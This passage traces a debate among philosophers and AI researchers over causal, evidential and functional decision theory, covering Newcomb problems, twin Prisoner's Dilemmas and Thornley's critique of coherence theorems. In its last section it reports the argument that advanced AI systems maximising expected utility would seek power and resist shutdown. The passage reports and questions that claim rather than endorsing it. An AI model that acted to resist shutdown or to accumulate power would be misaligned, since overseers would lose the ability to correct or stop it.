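MacAskill also objected that Yudkowsky and Soares were asking which method of choosing serves an agent best, whereas CDT and EDT are theories of which acts are rational. If he is right, someone who takes both full boxes and someone who takes only one may not really disagree. Philosophers and AI decision theorists argued about this again in November 2019 and in the summer of 2026.

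### Judging acts and judging procedures

Philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, the standard for judging an act, from a decision procedure, the method for choosing one. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill explains the difference with chess. Checkmate settles who has won, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will choose her moves badly. She does better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. Similarly, utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, but they may do more good by keeping promises and being kind to their friends than by calculating the effects of each act.

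Philosophers propose CDT and EDT as criteria for which acts are right. MacAskill collected the passages in which Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT gets the most utility, and found that they measure success in several ways. They sometimes count what "FDT agents" earn, sometimes the average over many repetitions of one dilemma, and sometimes what an agent would get in other possible worlds. He concluded that they most often ask which theory would earn an agent the most over its lifetime if the agent followed it. This is a question about procedures, so acts are right only indirectly, because they conform to the best procedure. He therefore said that FDT is "not playing the same game as CDT or EDT", and found it odd that a whole paper compares the three as rivals.

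MacAskill also doubted that FDT is the best decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares had argued that any parent would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. MacAskill replied that this depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want her to follow anything else. He added that no human brain could constantly do the calculations that any of the three theories requires, so the best procedure for a person consists mostly of rules of thumb. He expected the best code for an AI to be just as messy, and to depend on the machine's computing power and surroundings.

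MacAskill's own proposal, global CDT, answers both questions with one theory. We judge anything we like, whether an act, a disposition or a set of rules, by the expected value of what it causes. Parfit's hitchhiker shows how this works. Suppose the agent values his life at $1,000,000 and the driver judges 99% of people correctly. Before they meet, the two dispositions are worth:

- to pay: 0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $989,010
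- to refuse: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

The disposition to pay causes the rescue, so a causal decision theorist can recommend having it. Once the agent is in the city, paying only loses them $1,000, so the act is irrational by the same theory. MacAskill sees no contradiction, because it can be rational to have a disposition that leads to an irrational act.

He added that, under global CDT, one should be a cooperator in Prisoner's Dilemmas only if being one brings benefits, for example because other people can recognise a cooperator and treat her better. A twin in a sealed room who will never learn what the agent is like provides no such benefit, so global CDT gives the agent no reason to cooperate or to become a cooperator.

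Demski's answer, that one should judge policies by their expected utility under the prior, is also relevant to this charge. It implies that an act is right if the best policy prescribes it. On Demski's reading, then, the theory does compete with CDT over which acts are right, although it evaluates acts through policies.

### The EA Forum thread of November 2019

Two months after MacAskill's note, Buck Shlegeris, who did research and outreach at MIRI, took questions on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism. One reader was troubled that academic experts seemed sceptical of MIRI's decision theories, and quoted the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Greaves had said on a podcast that nobody had written up these theories as precisely and rigorously as CDT and EDT, and that she could not tell whether they were genuine competitors or "just some intriguing ideas" that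 might one day lead to a competitor.

Shlegeris said he understood MacAskill's and Schwarz's criticisms but found them unpersuasive, though he thought Schwarz was probably right that the FDT paper neglects relevant philosophical work. He also reported that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought the two groups mostly disagreed about which question decision theory should answer. Shlegeris suspected this was too charitable to the philosophers. He wanted to know whether sceptics would agree that nobody should build an AI that follows CDT.

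Ben Garfinkel, a researcher with some sympathy for CDT, replied that he agreed, as did the few other supporters of CDT he knew. He distinguished CDT as a criterion from CDT as a procedure. According to the criterion, a decision is rational only if it causes the largest expected gain in value. Building an AI is itself a decision, so someone who accepts the criterion should usually build an AI that takes one box, since it will usually bring better results than one that runs the CDT procedure. Garfinkel thought philosophers were debating criteria while AI researchers mostly wanted procedures, so AI researchers had little need for the philosophers' literature. He added that Yudkowsky and Soares had encouraged the confusion by describing their subject as "normative principles" in the paper's abstract.

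If Garfinkel was right, Greaves's complaint becomes more serious, because philosophers can debate a criterion before its details are settled, but a procedure has to be fully specified before a machine can run it.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI rejected this division of labour. He said that MIRI's researchers care mainly about the criterion, and that the word "functional" in FDT's name reflects this focus on which outputs an agent should produce rather than the steps by which it produces them. According to him, they study algorithms because writing one down often shows what a criterion implies. He pointed out that philosophers do this too, since Joyce and Arntzenius had both proposed step-by-step accounts of deliberation for Death in Damascus.

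Bensinger also denied that MIRI was looking for a decision theory to install in a machine. Its researchers thought that CDT and EDT gave strange advice because people misunderstood something basic about decision-making, and they hoped that clearing this up would help explain intelligence in general. He thought good decision-making was basically the same in a brain and a computer, just as arithmetic is the same for people and calculators. But he conceded that the FDT paper explains poorly how its ideas relate to the philosophical literature, and that MIRI was not very good at talking to philosophers.

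### Greene and the success-first approach

According to Bensinger, FDT belongs to a tradition that already existed in academic philosophy. Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), a chapter in Ahmed's edited volume on Newcomb's problem, starts from a taunt that one-boxers aim at causal decision theorists: "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Greene argues that the riches of EDT agents do not vindicate EDT, because their success does not generalise. They take one box in the ordinary problem but both in the transparent version, where they usually end up poor. He asks us to consider a theory whose followers get rich in worlds that contain both problems.

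The figures from Newcomb's problem show how much this matters. Suppose an agent meets each version once, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Its expected winnings are:

| Theory | Ordinary version | Transparent version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | $11,000 | $11,000 | $22,000 |
| EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | $1,001,000 |
| FDT | $990,000 | $990,010 | $1,980,010 |

Greene calls a theory "success-first" if the motive for proposing it is to connect rationality more closely with success, not to defend a particular account of expected utility. He finds several earlier examples, including David Gauthier's 1986 view that a disposition to choose is rational if and only if its holder can expect to do at least as well with it as with any other. Another is Christopher Meacham's 2010 proposal that if we expect one theory's followers to be richer than another's, we have some reason to favour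 the first theory.

On this approach, a decision theorist works like an engineer when inventing theories and like a scientist when testing them. The theorist measures how well each theory brings about what is ultimately valuable under certain idealised conditions. Greene compares this to a pharmaceutical scientist testing how well a medicine treats a disease. In his earlier dissertation, *Rationality and Success* (2013), Greene observes that standard decision theory makes agents privilege the perspective of the moment at which they decide. A success-first theorist need not give that moment special authority.

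The chapter supports Bensinger on one point. The claim that rational acts are the ones a successful agent performs is a criterion of rightness, and philosophers had defended versions of it for decades without any interest in building machines. Garfinkel accepted that the claim would depart significantly from mainstream opinion and that academic decision theorists should care whether it is true.

But the comparison with medicine also shows a weakness in the approach: the result of a trial can depend on which problems are included, as a drug trial's can depend on which patients are. Greene's worlds contain predictors who reward one-boxing. If they contained only the demon from Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge, who rewards people for being two-boxers in the ordinary problem, CDT would come out ahead. A success-first theorist therefore has to say which problems belong in the trial, and why. Yudkowsky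 and Soares faced the same task when they tried to define a fair decision problem.

### Two principles that cannot both hold

Garfinkel and Bensinger then argued directly about criteria. Bensinger's main objection to CDT was the familiar one that it doesn't endorse itself. Garfinkel agreed, but thought this was only weak evidence against CDT as a criterion. Many people believe that utilitarians would do more good if they didn't try to calculate the best act, yet few think this refutes utilitarianism. He quoted the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on consequentialism, which says that criteria can be "self-effacing without being self-refuting".

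Garfinkel thought the rival criterion had a worse fault, because it conflicts with the principle that it is never rational to make a decision that will definitely make things worse. He called this principle "Don't Make Things Worse". It is close to MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs, and the two sides disagree about it in Bomb. Garfinkel considered it more important than self-endorsement, but admitted that he could offer only his intuition. Bensinger answered that following the principle as a general policy makes things worse, and that under CDT itself, agents should give it up if they can.

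They also disagreed about what a CDT agent would turn itself into, which AI decision theorists call "son-of-CDT". When the agent rewrites itself, it can affect only what happens afterwards, so it has a reason to take one box if the predictor will study it after the change, but not if she has already studied it. Bensinger found this arbitrary and said no principle could justify the difference. In his example, a woman who adopts son-of-CDT at twenty joins in coordinated voting if she and the other voters came to think alike after that, but not if they think alike because they grew up together.

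Garfinkel doubted that she would take such similarities into account at all, since changing herself does not change how anyone else votes. He seems right about this example, because voters who merely resemble the agent do not respond to the change, whereas a predictor who reads her new program does. This makes son-of-CDT less arbitrary than Bensinger claimed, but also less like FDT.

Another participant asked whether any single criterion had to be correct. Arrow's theorem proves that no voting system can meet a certain set of attractive conditions, and the participant suggested that decision theory might be similar. Garfinkel replied that when people find that two of their beliefs about something conflict, they usually give up one of the beliefs rather than conclude that the thing doesn't exist. For example, someone who believes that a politician is both incompetent and successful at carrying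 out a secret plan would give up one of those beliefs but still believe that the politician exists. The other participant answered that rationality might instead be a loose collection of overlapping things that sometimes diverge.

Bensinger asked what could make "Don't Make Things Worse" correct. We can check a claim about carbon atoms against the world and a claim about chess against the rules. If the principle describes something people value for its own sake, he doubted that they value it enough to outweigh the other things they care about. If it is meant to be useful, he thought UDT was more useful. A causal decision theorist can deny that these are the only possibilities, but then she needs to explain what else would make the principle correct. Garfinkel allowed that there may be no correct criterion, in which case the question the philosophers are debating has no answer.

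### The quarrel of June 2026 and the commitment proposal

Nearly seven years later, Bentham's Bulldog restated the distinction as a criticism. The blogger wrote that decision theories are about which decisions are rational, not which dispositions are worth having or how to program an AI, and that anyone who cares only about programming should not claim to have a better decision theory than the philosophers. The blogger also argued that supporters of FDT can't appeal to winnings, because the theories disagree about which winnings count. In the smoking lesion problem, for example, EDT agents smoke less and tend to be healthier than other people, yet supporters of FDT don't count this in EDT's favour.

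One reader on LessWrong replied that Bentham's Bulldog was trying to "define your way to victory". Others said EDT agents look healthier only because of who has the lesion.

A commenter defending CDT made a more searching point. FDT's supporters often imagine an employer who can read minds and won't hire a CDT agent because he would steal from her. They suggest that he should adopt FDT before she decides. But a CDT agent who can choose to adopt FDT can presumably also bind himself not to steal, and would do so for ordinary causal reasons. The commenter asked why the story should let him adopt FDT but not bind himself.

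On 8 July, nine days after that post, Elias Schmied proposed a settlement in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*. He asked readers to suppose that the LessWrong writers had been wrong to think they were doing decision theory, and had really been studying the "great commitment" described earlier and what it requires of an agent.

This would adopt the philosophers' use of the word "rational", so taking both full boxes, keeping the driver's $1,000 and saving oneself from the bomb would all be rational. The AI decision theorists would keep nearly all their practical advice. Their technical work would become the study of which commitments are good, a subject philosophers could accept without giving up CDT.

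Schmied thinks his proposal goes further than global CDT, and illustrates this with counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin. On tails, she asks the agent for $100. On heads, she gives him $10,000 if she predicted that he would pay on tails. Before the toss, a disposition to pay is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so global CDT recommends acquiring it. But if the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails, no disposition he acquires then can earn him the $10,000, so global CDT gives him no reason to pay. The great commitment gives him one, because it covers cases he never foresaw. One commenter thought a theory of dispositions could provide the same reason, based on the disposition an ideal version of the agent's past self would have adopted.

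### How the two sides received it

Kenny Easwaran, one of the speakers in Cambridge in 2015, agreed with much of the diagnosis. He commented on Substack that CDT and FDT are both right but address different questions, because CDT picks out the rational act and FDT the rational decision algorithm. We naively expect the rational algorithm to produce the rational act, but he thinks Newcomb problems show that it sometimes doesn't. He compared this to the conflict between act and rule utilitarians, and said he had been making a similar point in his papers on FDT.

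Schmied answered that FDT's supporters do not believe this, since they claim that leaving the $1,000 behind is the correct *act*. Yudkowsky, who co-developed FDT, joined the discussion and confirmed it. He wrote that FDT does not compare algorithms as if the agent could swap one for another; the algorithm is fixed, and the agent asks only which output it should give. He called the alternative descriptions "common misunderstandings" of his theory, and so rejected the reading on which a philosopher had been willing to call it right.

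Yudkowsky also denied that the great commitment leads to FDT. He said that a CDT agent who makes it becomes a son-of-CDT agent, and loses races in which each agent tries to commit first. Schmied had anticipated this objection in a footnote, where he wrote that the two theories lead to different choices only if somebody predicted the agent accurately before it made the commitment. He thought that nobody had ever predicted a human being well enough for this to matter. This is a reasonable defence of the proposal as advice to people, but in making it Schmied concedes that the two theories are not equivalent.

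In the comments on *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Wei Dai objected that what "rational" means matters more than whether people find the recommendations palatable, partly because he had little idea what those recommendations were. He treats rationality as part of the question of what one should do. He also feared that wording that was easier to accept would win supporters quickly but leave everyone more confused later. Schmied suggested that rationality might have two parts, one concerned with decisions and the other with commitments. He also said that he meant the proposal as a way to begin a conversation and did not want LessWrong's writers to adopt it as their real view.

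Some sceptics of FDT were also dissatisfied. One Substack commenter said that without its claim about rational acts, FDT is left with only the trivial claim that an agent who could choose an algorithm in advance should choose a good one. Another said they would pay a few hundred dollars to honour a past commitment but would not burn to death to honour one.

Readers of LessWrong nevertheless much preferred the proposal to the attack. They gave the proposal 61 points and the post by Bentham's Bulldog −13, according to the list of links under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. This may have more to do with tone than argument. Schmied himself doesn't think the dispute is verbal. In *Decision theory and metaphysics*, the series that begins with his proposal, he argues that the full LessWrong view makes sense only with certain metaphysical claims, which he then defends.

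### A disagreement that survives the definitions

One can test whether a dispute is verbal by banning the disputed word, in this case "rational", and seeing whether any disagreement remains. Both sides agree that when an agent sees two full boxes, taking both causes it to have $1,000 more. They also agree that a policy of taking one box has the higher expected payoff under the prior probabilities. Much of the quarrel over the transparent boxes therefore disappears without the word, and Christiano and Garfinkel were right to that extent.

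The question of what to build remains open when the machines have different designers. Garfinkel suggested that all sides would design a pair of twin machines to cooperate with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. That is true if one designer builds both, because her design causes both to cooperate. But suppose there are two designers who reason alike, know that they do, and cannot communicate. Each builds one machine and wants only her own machine to win as much as possible. The payoffs are those of the earlier dilemma, and neither machine can inspect the other.

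A designer who follows CDT reasons that her design has no effect on the other machine. Whatever the other machine does, hers will win $1,000 more by defecting, so she builds a defector. The other designer does the same, and each machine wins $1,000. Designers who follow FDT each treat the other's design as depending on the same reasoning as their own. They build cooperators, and each machine wins $1,000,000.

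| Question | Supporters of CDT | Supporters of FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Both boxes are full. Which act causes the agent to have more? | two boxes | two boxes |
| Which policy for that case does best by the prior? | one box | one box |
| One designer builds both twins. What should she build? | cooperators | cooperators |
| Two like-minded designers build one twin each. What should each build? | a defector | a cooperator |

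In the last row, both sides are answering the question about procedures, which supposedly belongs to AI researchers. Choosing a procedure is itself an act, so the old disagreement about what an act can influence applies to that choice too. A designer who reasons by CDT also has no reason to make the great commitment, because committing herself to build a cooperator would not cause the other designer to build one. Schmied's own classification allows for this, since he separates the question of what depends on a choice from that of whether to keep past commitments.

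FDT still lacks the theory of similarity that its answer in the last row needs. EDT also favours cooperators here, if each designer regards her own choice as good evidence of the other's. Garfinkel came close to this result in 2019. He had argued that the criteria mostly agree about which machines to build, but after the exchange about the voters he wrote that he was less sure, because cases of cooperation without causal contact might be a real exception.

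## Joe Carlsmith's conversations with MIRI researchers, 2021 and 2022

In the summer of 2021, Joe Carlsmith was writing an essay whose main example is also a pair of twin machines that must each cooperate or defect. Carlsmith, who had trained in philosophy, worked at Open Philanthropy, which gave grants to MIRI. He and Nick Beckstead, a colleague with a similar background, asked MIRI researchers Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant and Rob Bensinger some questions about FDT. Bensinger published the chat on 25 August as *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*. When a reader asked why Open Philanthropy had taken up the subject, Carlsmith answered that his interest was mostly personal. In October 2022, Nate Soares published his notes on the finished essay with Carlsmith's replies.

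### What MIRI's researchers meant by FDT

Carlsmith began by asking for a problem in which FDT and an updateless version of EDT give different answers. He had taken FDT to be an updateless CDT, which judges policies by the prior and uses causal counterfactuals to work out their results. The MIRI researchers told him this was too specific. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Garrabrant separates three choices that a decision theorist has to make:

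- whether an agent should think of itself as an algorithm or as a physical object
- whether it should evaluate its options causally, as in CDT, or evidentially, as in EDT
- whether it should be updateless

Garrabrant said that FDT was mostly about identifying with one's algorithm, an idea he thought most decision theorists had never really considered. The three researchers agreed about this but disagreed about the rest.

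| Choice | Demski | Garrabrant | Bensinger, on the aim of the FDT paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| algorithm or object | algorithm | algorithm | algorithm |
| causal or evidential | open | controversial; perhaps evidential for an ideal reasoner | left open |
| updateless or not | open | MIRI's consensus favours updateless | updateless |

Demski and Bensinger also disagreed about what "FDT" covers. Demski said that FDT without updatelessness is basically Yudkowsky's older timeless decision theory. Bensinger replied that nobody had meant "FDT" to include that theory, but admitted that Yudkowsky and Soares's paper had obscured the matter. MIRI had expected causal counterfactuals to be easier to explain, and the paper did not make it clear that a version of FDT could do without them. According to Bensinger, Soares recalled that one reason Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, declined to be a co-author was that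 he did not accept FDT's use of causal graphs for impossible suppositions. Dai hoped instead to condition on the agent's output in the ordinary way, using probabilities for logical facts.

Garrabrant thought that updateless EDT was right for an ideal reasoner, but that an agent which wrongly pretends to be one can cause a catastrophe. Demski expected better concepts to remove this paradox. He was less sure about updatelessness, because he didn't know which prior an agent should use or whether realistic agents have a prior at all. At times he had thought the idea was doomed and that MIRI would need another way to justify paying in cases like counterfactual mugging.

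That case also answered Carlsmith's question about how an agent can evaluate whole policies and still fail to be updateless. A policy of paying does well when judged by the prior probabilities, but an agent that has seen the coin land tails gives heads a probability of zero, so it expects the policy only to lose $100.

Carlsmith then asked whether people who think EDT and CDT agree in practice expect EDT to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Demski said it depends on whether the predictor knows the agent's choice better than the agent does. If so, an EDT agent will learn that its choice is evidence of what is in the box, and will take one box. A CDT agent that learns about causes by experiment might do the same, since no experiment would show that its choice has no effect. If the agent predicts itself at least as well as the predictor does, its choice gives it no further evidence about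 the box, and it takes both. This answer is close to Eells's tickle defence, but Demski treats the agent's self-knowledge as varying from case to case.

Beckstead asked what it means for other agents to "sufficiently resemble" oneself. He also asked how many votes, besides his own, he should expect his candidate to gain if he votes. Demski answered that the number depends on how strongly Beckstead's decision correlates with other people's, perhaps after Beckstead sets aside some of what he knows, which usually strengthens the correlation. Demski added that such reasoning rarely makes a difference in practice, because very few voters reason that way.

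A commenter proposed a small example without working it out. Ten people vote, and each has the same chance of voting for candidate A, which is equally likely to be 60% or 40%. If you vote for A, the 60% case becomes 60% likely, and each other voter's chance of choosing A becomes 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. If you vote for B, that chance becomes 48%. Voting for A rather than B is therefore evidence of 9 × 0.04 = 0.36 additional votes for A.

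This answers Beckstead's question for an EDT agent. An FDT agent would also need to know whether the voters lean the same way because they reason alike, which it cannot infer from correlation alone.

### The copy's whiteboard

Two days after Bensinger posted the chat, Carlsmith (2021) argued in *Can you control the past?* that CDT is wrong because people can in a sense control things they do not cause. He asks the reader to imagine being a deterministic program that wants money only for itself. The authorities copy the program, move the copy far away, and give both exactly the same inputs: a room, a whiteboard and some markers. Each can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself, which makes this a twin Prisoner's Dilemma.

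No signal could pass between the rooms in time to affect the choice. Yet if you write a sentence on your whiteboard, the same sentence appears on your copy's. Even if someone offered you $10 million to make the boards differ, you would fail, however whimsically you tried to behave. Carlsmith concludes that you can choose what your copy writes, which he calls "acausal control".

Suppose an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) plays a prisoner's dilemma against its copy and thinks the copy has a 1% chance of cooperating. It values cooperation at $10,000 and defection at $11,000. But if it does cooperate, it should expect $1,000,000, because its copy is certain to do the same. Carlsmith objects that CDT has the agent compare sums it has no reason to expect. A causal decision theorist can reply that the sums measure how much each act would contribute, given whatever the copy is going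 to do, and aren't meant as forecasts.

The control also extends to the past. Suppose the authorities made the copy on Monday and you both choose on Friday. Your state on Monday and the program's rules already settled how you would respond to Friday's inputs. Carlsmith accepts compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even if earlier events determine it. If you choose freely on Friday, you therefore decide what Monday's program was always going to do. You can't change its output the way you might replace the milk in your fridge with juice. But in a deterministic world you can't change the future that way either, and you still make decisions about it.

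A LessWrong commenter thought this reasoning ruled out too little. If the program is in fact going to defect, it is as impossible for both twins to cooperate as for only one to cooperate. Anything then follows from supposing that you cooperate, including that your twin would still have defected. This is another form of the problem with counterpossibles. But it doesn't make all the outcomes equal, because before you choose, you know that you and your twin will match, though you don't know which choice you will both make.

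Some causal decision theorists might accept that the past depends on one's choice. In discussing a related argument by Arif Ahmed, Schwarz cites the philosopher Cian Dorr's case that in a deterministic world the past depends counterfactually on the present. A version of CDT that uses such counterfactuals can make the same recommendations as Ahmed, a critic of CDT, though Ahmed objects that it relies on a non-causal relation. Whether this version would tell the twins to cooperate depends on what else would have been different. If you had acted differently only because of something that happened after the copying, your copy might still have defected.

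### Practice with play money

Carlsmith takes another argument from Gary Drescher. Suppose you could practise Newcomb's problem with play money as often as you liked. Box B would be full whenever you took one box and empty whenever you took two, even if you changed your mind at the last moment. Carlsmith expects that by the time you played for real money, you would feel that you were deciding what the box contained.

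Carlsmith tests this argument on the smoking lesion problem, where many people think abstaining from smoking is foolish. Suppose half the population has the lesion, and you abstain in a million practice lives. If the correlation holds, you are born without the lesion almost every time, so you seem to control how common it is, and abstaining looks less foolish. If it doesn't hold, the correlation has broken down because you can behave as you please. He admits that the correlation may also break down in some versions of Newcomb's problem, and that the sense of control is weaker in those versions.

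He also rejects the idea, familiar from the debate over Bomb, that a CDT agent could take one box because it might be the predictor's simulation. This reasoning fails for selfish agents, and it doesn't help in the twins case, where nobody makes a prediction.

On the EA Forum, one commenter suggested that causal decision theory, like Newtonian physics, has a limited range rather than being wrong, and that it works wherever other agents cannot predict one's choice. Carlsmith agreed about the cases but said he was looking for a theory that gets all of them right.

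### Carlsmith's doubts about EDT and UDT

Carlsmith has some sympathy for EDT, because it uses the payoffs that an agent should expect. But he regards XOR blackmail as a serious counterexample, and compares it with a case of his own in which a predictor writes to everyone once a year asking for $1,000, and gives termites to those she predicts will refuse. He finds paying more sensible in this case, although the house already either has termites or doesn't when the letter arrives. In XOR blackmail, being willing to pay affects only how many letters one gets, not whether one gets termites. He suspects that this difference matters more than whether the termites are in the past.

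XOR blackmail leads Carlsmith towards the updateless idea of following the policy one would have wanted to commit to. He doesn't think MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs is a decisive objection to this, and he thinks the dispute about Parfit's hitchhiker is partly over the word "rational". But he can't tell what policy one would have wanted to commit to.

Carlsmith uses a version of counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin flip with a digit of pi. A predictor asks you for $1,000 because the digit is odd. Had it been even, she would have given you $1,000,000 if she predicted that you would pay if the digit were odd. To see why you should pay, you have to imagine knowing about the offer but not the digit, and you may never have been in that position. Carlsmith asks how far back an agent should go when choosing a policy. He does not want to follow one he would have chosen as an ignorant child,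 let alone as a soul before birth that might not know any arithmetic.

Even a well-chosen starting point might not settle what to do. Before you were stranded in the desert, you might have wanted to commit to paying the driver, or to refusing his help so that your younger self would stay out of deserts. Carlsmith jokes that you might commit to building statues to logically impossible gods. Once a theory allows an agent to accept a guaranteed loss, he sees little to stop it from recommending something absurd. In the chat, Demski had already raised the problem of choosing a prior, so Carlsmith was pressing a doubt that existed within MIRI.

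Carlsmith is also cautious about applying these ideas. He asks whether, if people reason in similar ways, hoping that the guards in a First World War prison camp were kind gives him a reason to be kind now. He thinks the correlation between his choice and theirs may be too weak, and advises people not to do things that look stupid by ordinary standards.

### Soares on what "I" refers to

Soares called the essay a great review of decision theories, but thought the whiteboard seemed magical only because Carlsmith used "you" for a single body. If two identical copies have made the same observations, Soares sees no further fact about which of them is you. In his view, you are both, so both bodies move when you act.

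Soares also distinguished a person from the much smaller algorithm they use for simple decisions. A predictor might know whether you will take one box without being able to predict what you would draw on a whiteboard. In that case, Soares would say that the algorithm, rather than you, controls the prediction. He compared this to someone checking whether 7 divides 1,331 and betting on the answer. If someone else later tests whether 1,331 is prime, their calculation includes the same step, but it would be odd to say that this longer calculation caused the bet.

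Carlsmith said that this would still feel magical to him, because he identifies with his whole self. If an alien ten light-years away used his algorithm, he would feel that he controlled something very distant. Soares asked him to imagine the two of them playing a stag hunt, in which each does best by hunting the stag if the other does too. They would both make the same simple calculation and choose the stag, but neither would control the other. Carlsmith found the example useful and was happy to let Soares use "I" as he preferred. He thought they were close to arguing about the best way to talk.

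Carlsmith asked whether Soares controlled the output of his own algorithm. Soares answered that the algorithm controlled *him*, and that he could not make it take two boxes because it always maximises utility. He allowed that this is less true of someone still deciding between CDT and FDT, since much more of that person's character affects the choice.

An Alignment Forum commenter objected that a predictor might know what each theory recommends but not which theory an undecided person will adopt. The contents of the box then do not depend on the person's choice of theory, so the person gains nothing by adopting a theory that recommends taking one box. Undecided people are also the most likely to want a decision theorist's advice. Soares's distinction between a person and an algorithm therefore leaves it unclear why they should follow FDT.

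### Is refusing to pay the driver a real possibility?

Soares denied that an FDT agent ever passes up a guaranteed payoff. A CDT agent thinks it could defect while its twin cooperates, but Soares said this outcome is impossible. He said the same about reaching the city in Parfit's hitchhiker and then not paying. If the driver predicts accurately, people who would not pay never get there, so an agent who imagines not paying should imagine dying in the desert.

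Carlsmith replied that a critic would find this worse than breaking MacAskill's principle, because it is strange to call a certain loss rational but simply false to say that the agent would be in the desert. Soares agreed that this was a fair objection to his actual position, unlike the charge of rejecting guaranteed payoffs, but the two still disagreed about who was right. Demski's defence of FDT, by contrast, had not required the agent to deny that it could keep the money.

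Soares illustrated his view with another choice, between a cookie and a bonk on the head, where the person describing the problem adds that you are going to choose the bonk. Taking the cookie would make the description false, so you need to know what happens if you take it. We do know this in the hitchhiker's story, where people die if they would make the description false by not paying.

To account for drivers who make mistakes, Soares considered separately the cases where the driver was correct and where he was not. He believed he could prove that decision theories that disagree about a problem must also disagree when the predictor is perfect, though he had only jotted the proof down. Carlsmith asked whether he meant "correct" or "reliable", since a driver who tosses a coin can be correct by luck. Soares said he had simplified, and agreed that what matters is whether the prediction was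 sensitive to the agent's choice. If the driver reasons correctly about the agent 95% of the time and otherwise guesses at random, he is right 97.5% of the time. They agreed that the two descriptions are not always interchangeable.

Carlsmith then raised a harder objection. Suppose the driver wants $10,000 and the agent values his life at $1,000,000. Let *q* be the probability that the prediction was sensitive to what the agent would do. On Soares's view, refusing to pay has these consequences:

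- if the prediction was sensitive, the agent loses $1,000,000
- if it was not, he loses nothing

Refusing therefore costs *q* × $1,000,000 on average, and the agent should pay if *q* is more than 1%. But the agent is already in the city. Carlsmith suggested that if the agent doesn't pay, this shows that the prediction was not sensitive. In that case *q* is zero, and the agent can keep the money.

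Soares said that some theories do recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem but two when both are visibly full, but that he knew of nobody who seriously advocated such a theory. Carlsmith pointed out that EDT does this. Soares conceded and said he should have added a condition, such as refusing XOR blackmail. He still thought agents following such theories were easy to blackmail, and noted that they would pay to change themselves before meeting another driver.

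His main objection was that the agent does not control how well the driver reasons. For the same reason, it would be odd to think taking the cookie could affect a coin that almost always lands "bonk", even if someone had said your choice would match the coin. Soares therefore holds *q* fixed whatever the agent does, much as a causal decision theorist does with the contents of the box. Carlsmith said he was still confused about this, and compared it to the question of whether smokers control how common the lesion is. They left the question open.

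Soares also argued that an agent's behaviour should not change abruptly when a perfect predictor becomes an almost perfect one. If not paying contradicts the story when the driver is certain to be right, it should still probably do so when he is almost certain to be right. Carlsmith said this helped him understand Soares's thinking, but did not say he accepted the argument.

### What talking directly allowed

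In these conversations, each side could correct misunderstandings before anyone built an argument on them. Carlsmith needed one question to get Soares to replace "correct" with "reliable", and another to remind him of EDT. MacAskill, by contrast, had warned that he would probably have no time for comments on his critique, and Schwarz seems to have received no public reply from Yudkowsky or Soares. Carlsmith and Beckstead also saw in the chat how much MIRI's researchers disagreed about FDT, which they could not have learned from the paper.

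The participants already agreed about a lot, which helped. Carlsmith rejected causal decision theory and said that MIRI's work had heavily influenced him. He objected that Soares's account of the hitchhiker was simply false, but he was speaking for an imagined critic. A committed causal decision theorist would probably have pressed that objection much further.

Because the conversations were informal, they also left some claims unsupported. Soares told Carlsmith that whenever a predictor does better than chance, one can repeatedly take money from a CDT agent by selling the agent contracts that pay out in situations it wrongly considers possible. When Carlsmith asked where he could read the argument, Soares guessed that it might be in *Cheating Death in Damascus* or another paper by Levinstein.

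## Elliott Thornley's challenge to coherence theorems, 2023

Soares's claim that one can repeatedly take money from a CDT agent is one of a larger family of arguments. AI researchers had long held that an agent that does not maximise expected utility will sometimes throw away things it values, and many of them cited theorems as proof. In February 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who posts as EJT, replied in *There are no coherence theorems* that none of the theorems proves this. He wrote the post during a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety and later worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Readers could check much of his case by looking up the theorems, which is rarely possible in arguments about Newcomb's problem.

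### What the theorems prove

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* gives the usual example. Someone prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. She will pay a penny to swap her apple for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. She ends up with the apple she started with and three cents less. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

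Thornley sets out the general argument as follows:

1. According to certain "coherence theorems", an agent is liable to choose a dominated strategy unless one can represent it as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not choose dominated strategies.
3. So one will be able to represent them as maximising expected utility.

Some people argue from coherence theorems that advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility, because otherwise they would be liable to pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. People who make this argument often add that such systems will seek power and resist being shut down, so Thornley considers it a moderately important part of the case that AI threatens humanity's survival.

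Thornley traces the first premise to a 2007 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and finds versions of it in about a dozen later works, including Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. Some versions are cautious. Grace (2021), for example, allows in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the situations in which an agent would lose out may never arise. Thornley rejects this version too, because he denies that any theorem guarantees even one possible situation in which the agent would choose a dominated strategy.

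The best-known of the theorems is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that one can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. The axioms apply to lotteries, which are options whose outcomes may depend on chance:

- **Completeness:** for any X and Y, the agent finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X.
- **Transitivity:** if it finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
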